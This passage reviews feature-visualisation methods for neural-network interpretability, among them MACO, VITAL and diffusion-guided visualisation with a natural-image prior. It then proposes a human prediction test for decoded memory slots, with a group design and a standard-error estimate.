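Several newer methods aim to produce natural-looking pictures with less influence from a generator. *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization* (2023) introduces MACO, which treats an image as a sum of waves. It fixes each wave's strength at a value typical of photographs and changes only the waves' positions, so it needs no learned generator. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a test of MACO on the task with covered squares. Among 174 participants, the choice of visualisation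 method significantly affected how often people picked the right image.

VITAL adjusts an image until its activations have a similar distribution to those of photographs, rather than maximising activation directly. For a class, Görgün and colleagues record the distribution of activations that a set of photographs produces in several layers, and use it as the target. For units inside the network, they use patches of photographs that activate the unit strongly and give more weight to the activations that matter for that unit.

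In a study with 58 people, participants judged that VITAL's pictures matched a given class name or set of image patches better than earlier methods' pictures did. Their own descriptions of VITAL's pictures were also closer to the correct class. However, VITAL builds its pictures to resemble reference photographs, so they may show features that those photographs share but the unit ignores. The weighting for internal units is meant to reduce this risk, for example by keeping grass out of the picture for a unit that detects birds' beaks.

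Generators are still in use too. *DEXTER* (2025) describes a system that adjusts a text prompt until Stable Diffusion, an image generator whose parameters stay fixed, draws something that excites the chosen neurons. Zhou and colleagues object that a prompt can't express every visual feature. Their own method guides a diffusion model directly, aiming to draw images from the distribution

$$q(x) \propto p(x)\, e^{\beta s(x)},$$

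where $p(x)$ is the model's estimate of how probable an image is among natural images and $\beta$ sets the strength of the guidance. It therefore gives a range of images instead of a single extreme one.

The formula also makes the influence of the prior explicit. For two images $a$ and $b$,

$$\frac{q(a)}{q(b)} = \frac{p(a)}{p(b)}\, e^{\beta\,(s(a) - s(b))}.$$

If images $a$ and $b$ activate the unit equally but $a$ is 1,000 times as probable among natural images, $a$ is also 1,000 times as probable in the visualisation. With $\beta = 1$, $b$ would need an activation about 6.9 higher to appear as often as $a$. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that a natural-image prior can bias explanations toward natural-looking images, so that they miss unnatural patterns that matter to the network.

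Four people and two AI models rated sets of pictures for 100 randomly chosen features of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2. They scored how clearly each set showed a common theme, on a scale from 1 to 4. The people's average was 2.92 for the new method, 1.92 for MACO and 1.95 for a method that adjusts prompts. All three methods' pictures activated the features about equally, so stronger activation doesn't explain the difference. But a clear theme may not help anyone predict what a feature does, and the raters didn't score real photographs for comparison.

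### A prediction test for slots

Decoded slots need a similar test, with the inputs that match each slot most strongly as the baseline. Suppose that a memory has learned from all ten digits. The researcher picks slots at random, or uses the whole table, and divides participants into groups that see different material for each slot:

| Material | What the group's score would show |
|---|---|
| Nothing | How well people do by guessing which digits are unusual or prominent |
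| The decoded slot | How much the picture helps |
| The picture of a different slot | Whether any digit would have helped as much |
| The nine real inputs with the highest addressing weights | Whether decoding adds anything to simply looking at examples |

All participants then answer two kinds of question. To test predictions about reading, they see two new inputs and choose the one for which the network reads the slot more heavily. Both inputs should show the same digit, since participants might otherwise be able to answer from the class alone. To test predictions about deletion, they see two inputs and choose the one whose output will change more when the researcher deletes the slot. These inputs should give the slot similar addressing weights, so that participants can't succeed just by predicting how heavily the network reads it.

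The groups needn't be very large. If accuracy is around 70%, the standard error for 1,000 answers is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{1{,}000}} \approx 1.4 \text{ percentage points},$$

and about 2 points for the difference between two groups. A gap of 8 points would be easy to detect, although answers from the same person or about the same slot aren't independent, so the real uncertainty would be greater.

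The best material may differ between the two kinds of question. Real inputs show directly what makes the network read a slot, so they will probably be hard to improve on for the first kind. A decoded slot shows something about what the slot contributes to the output, so it could work better for the second, as the descriptions based on promoted words did in language models. If the decoded slot is less useful for both, researchers should publish the matching inputs instead.

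As far as we know, nobody has run such a test on memory slots. The case study in *Fast-weight Product Key Memory* shows what the slots hold but does not test whether people can predict a read. *STAPLE* (2026) reports an intervention on a language model that picks a memory row according to the current token. When researchers replaced the row for "60" with the row for "120" and left the question unchanged, the model's intermediate results and final answer changed as if the question had said 120. In that example, knowing which token a row belonged to was enough to predict the effect of the swap, but the researchers did not test how well people could make such predictions in general. *Combining Transformers with Natural Language Explanations* (2021) describes a memory that contains readable sentences and measures how often the model selects a correct one. The paper acknowledges that measuring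 interpretability directly would require studies with people, which the team had not done.
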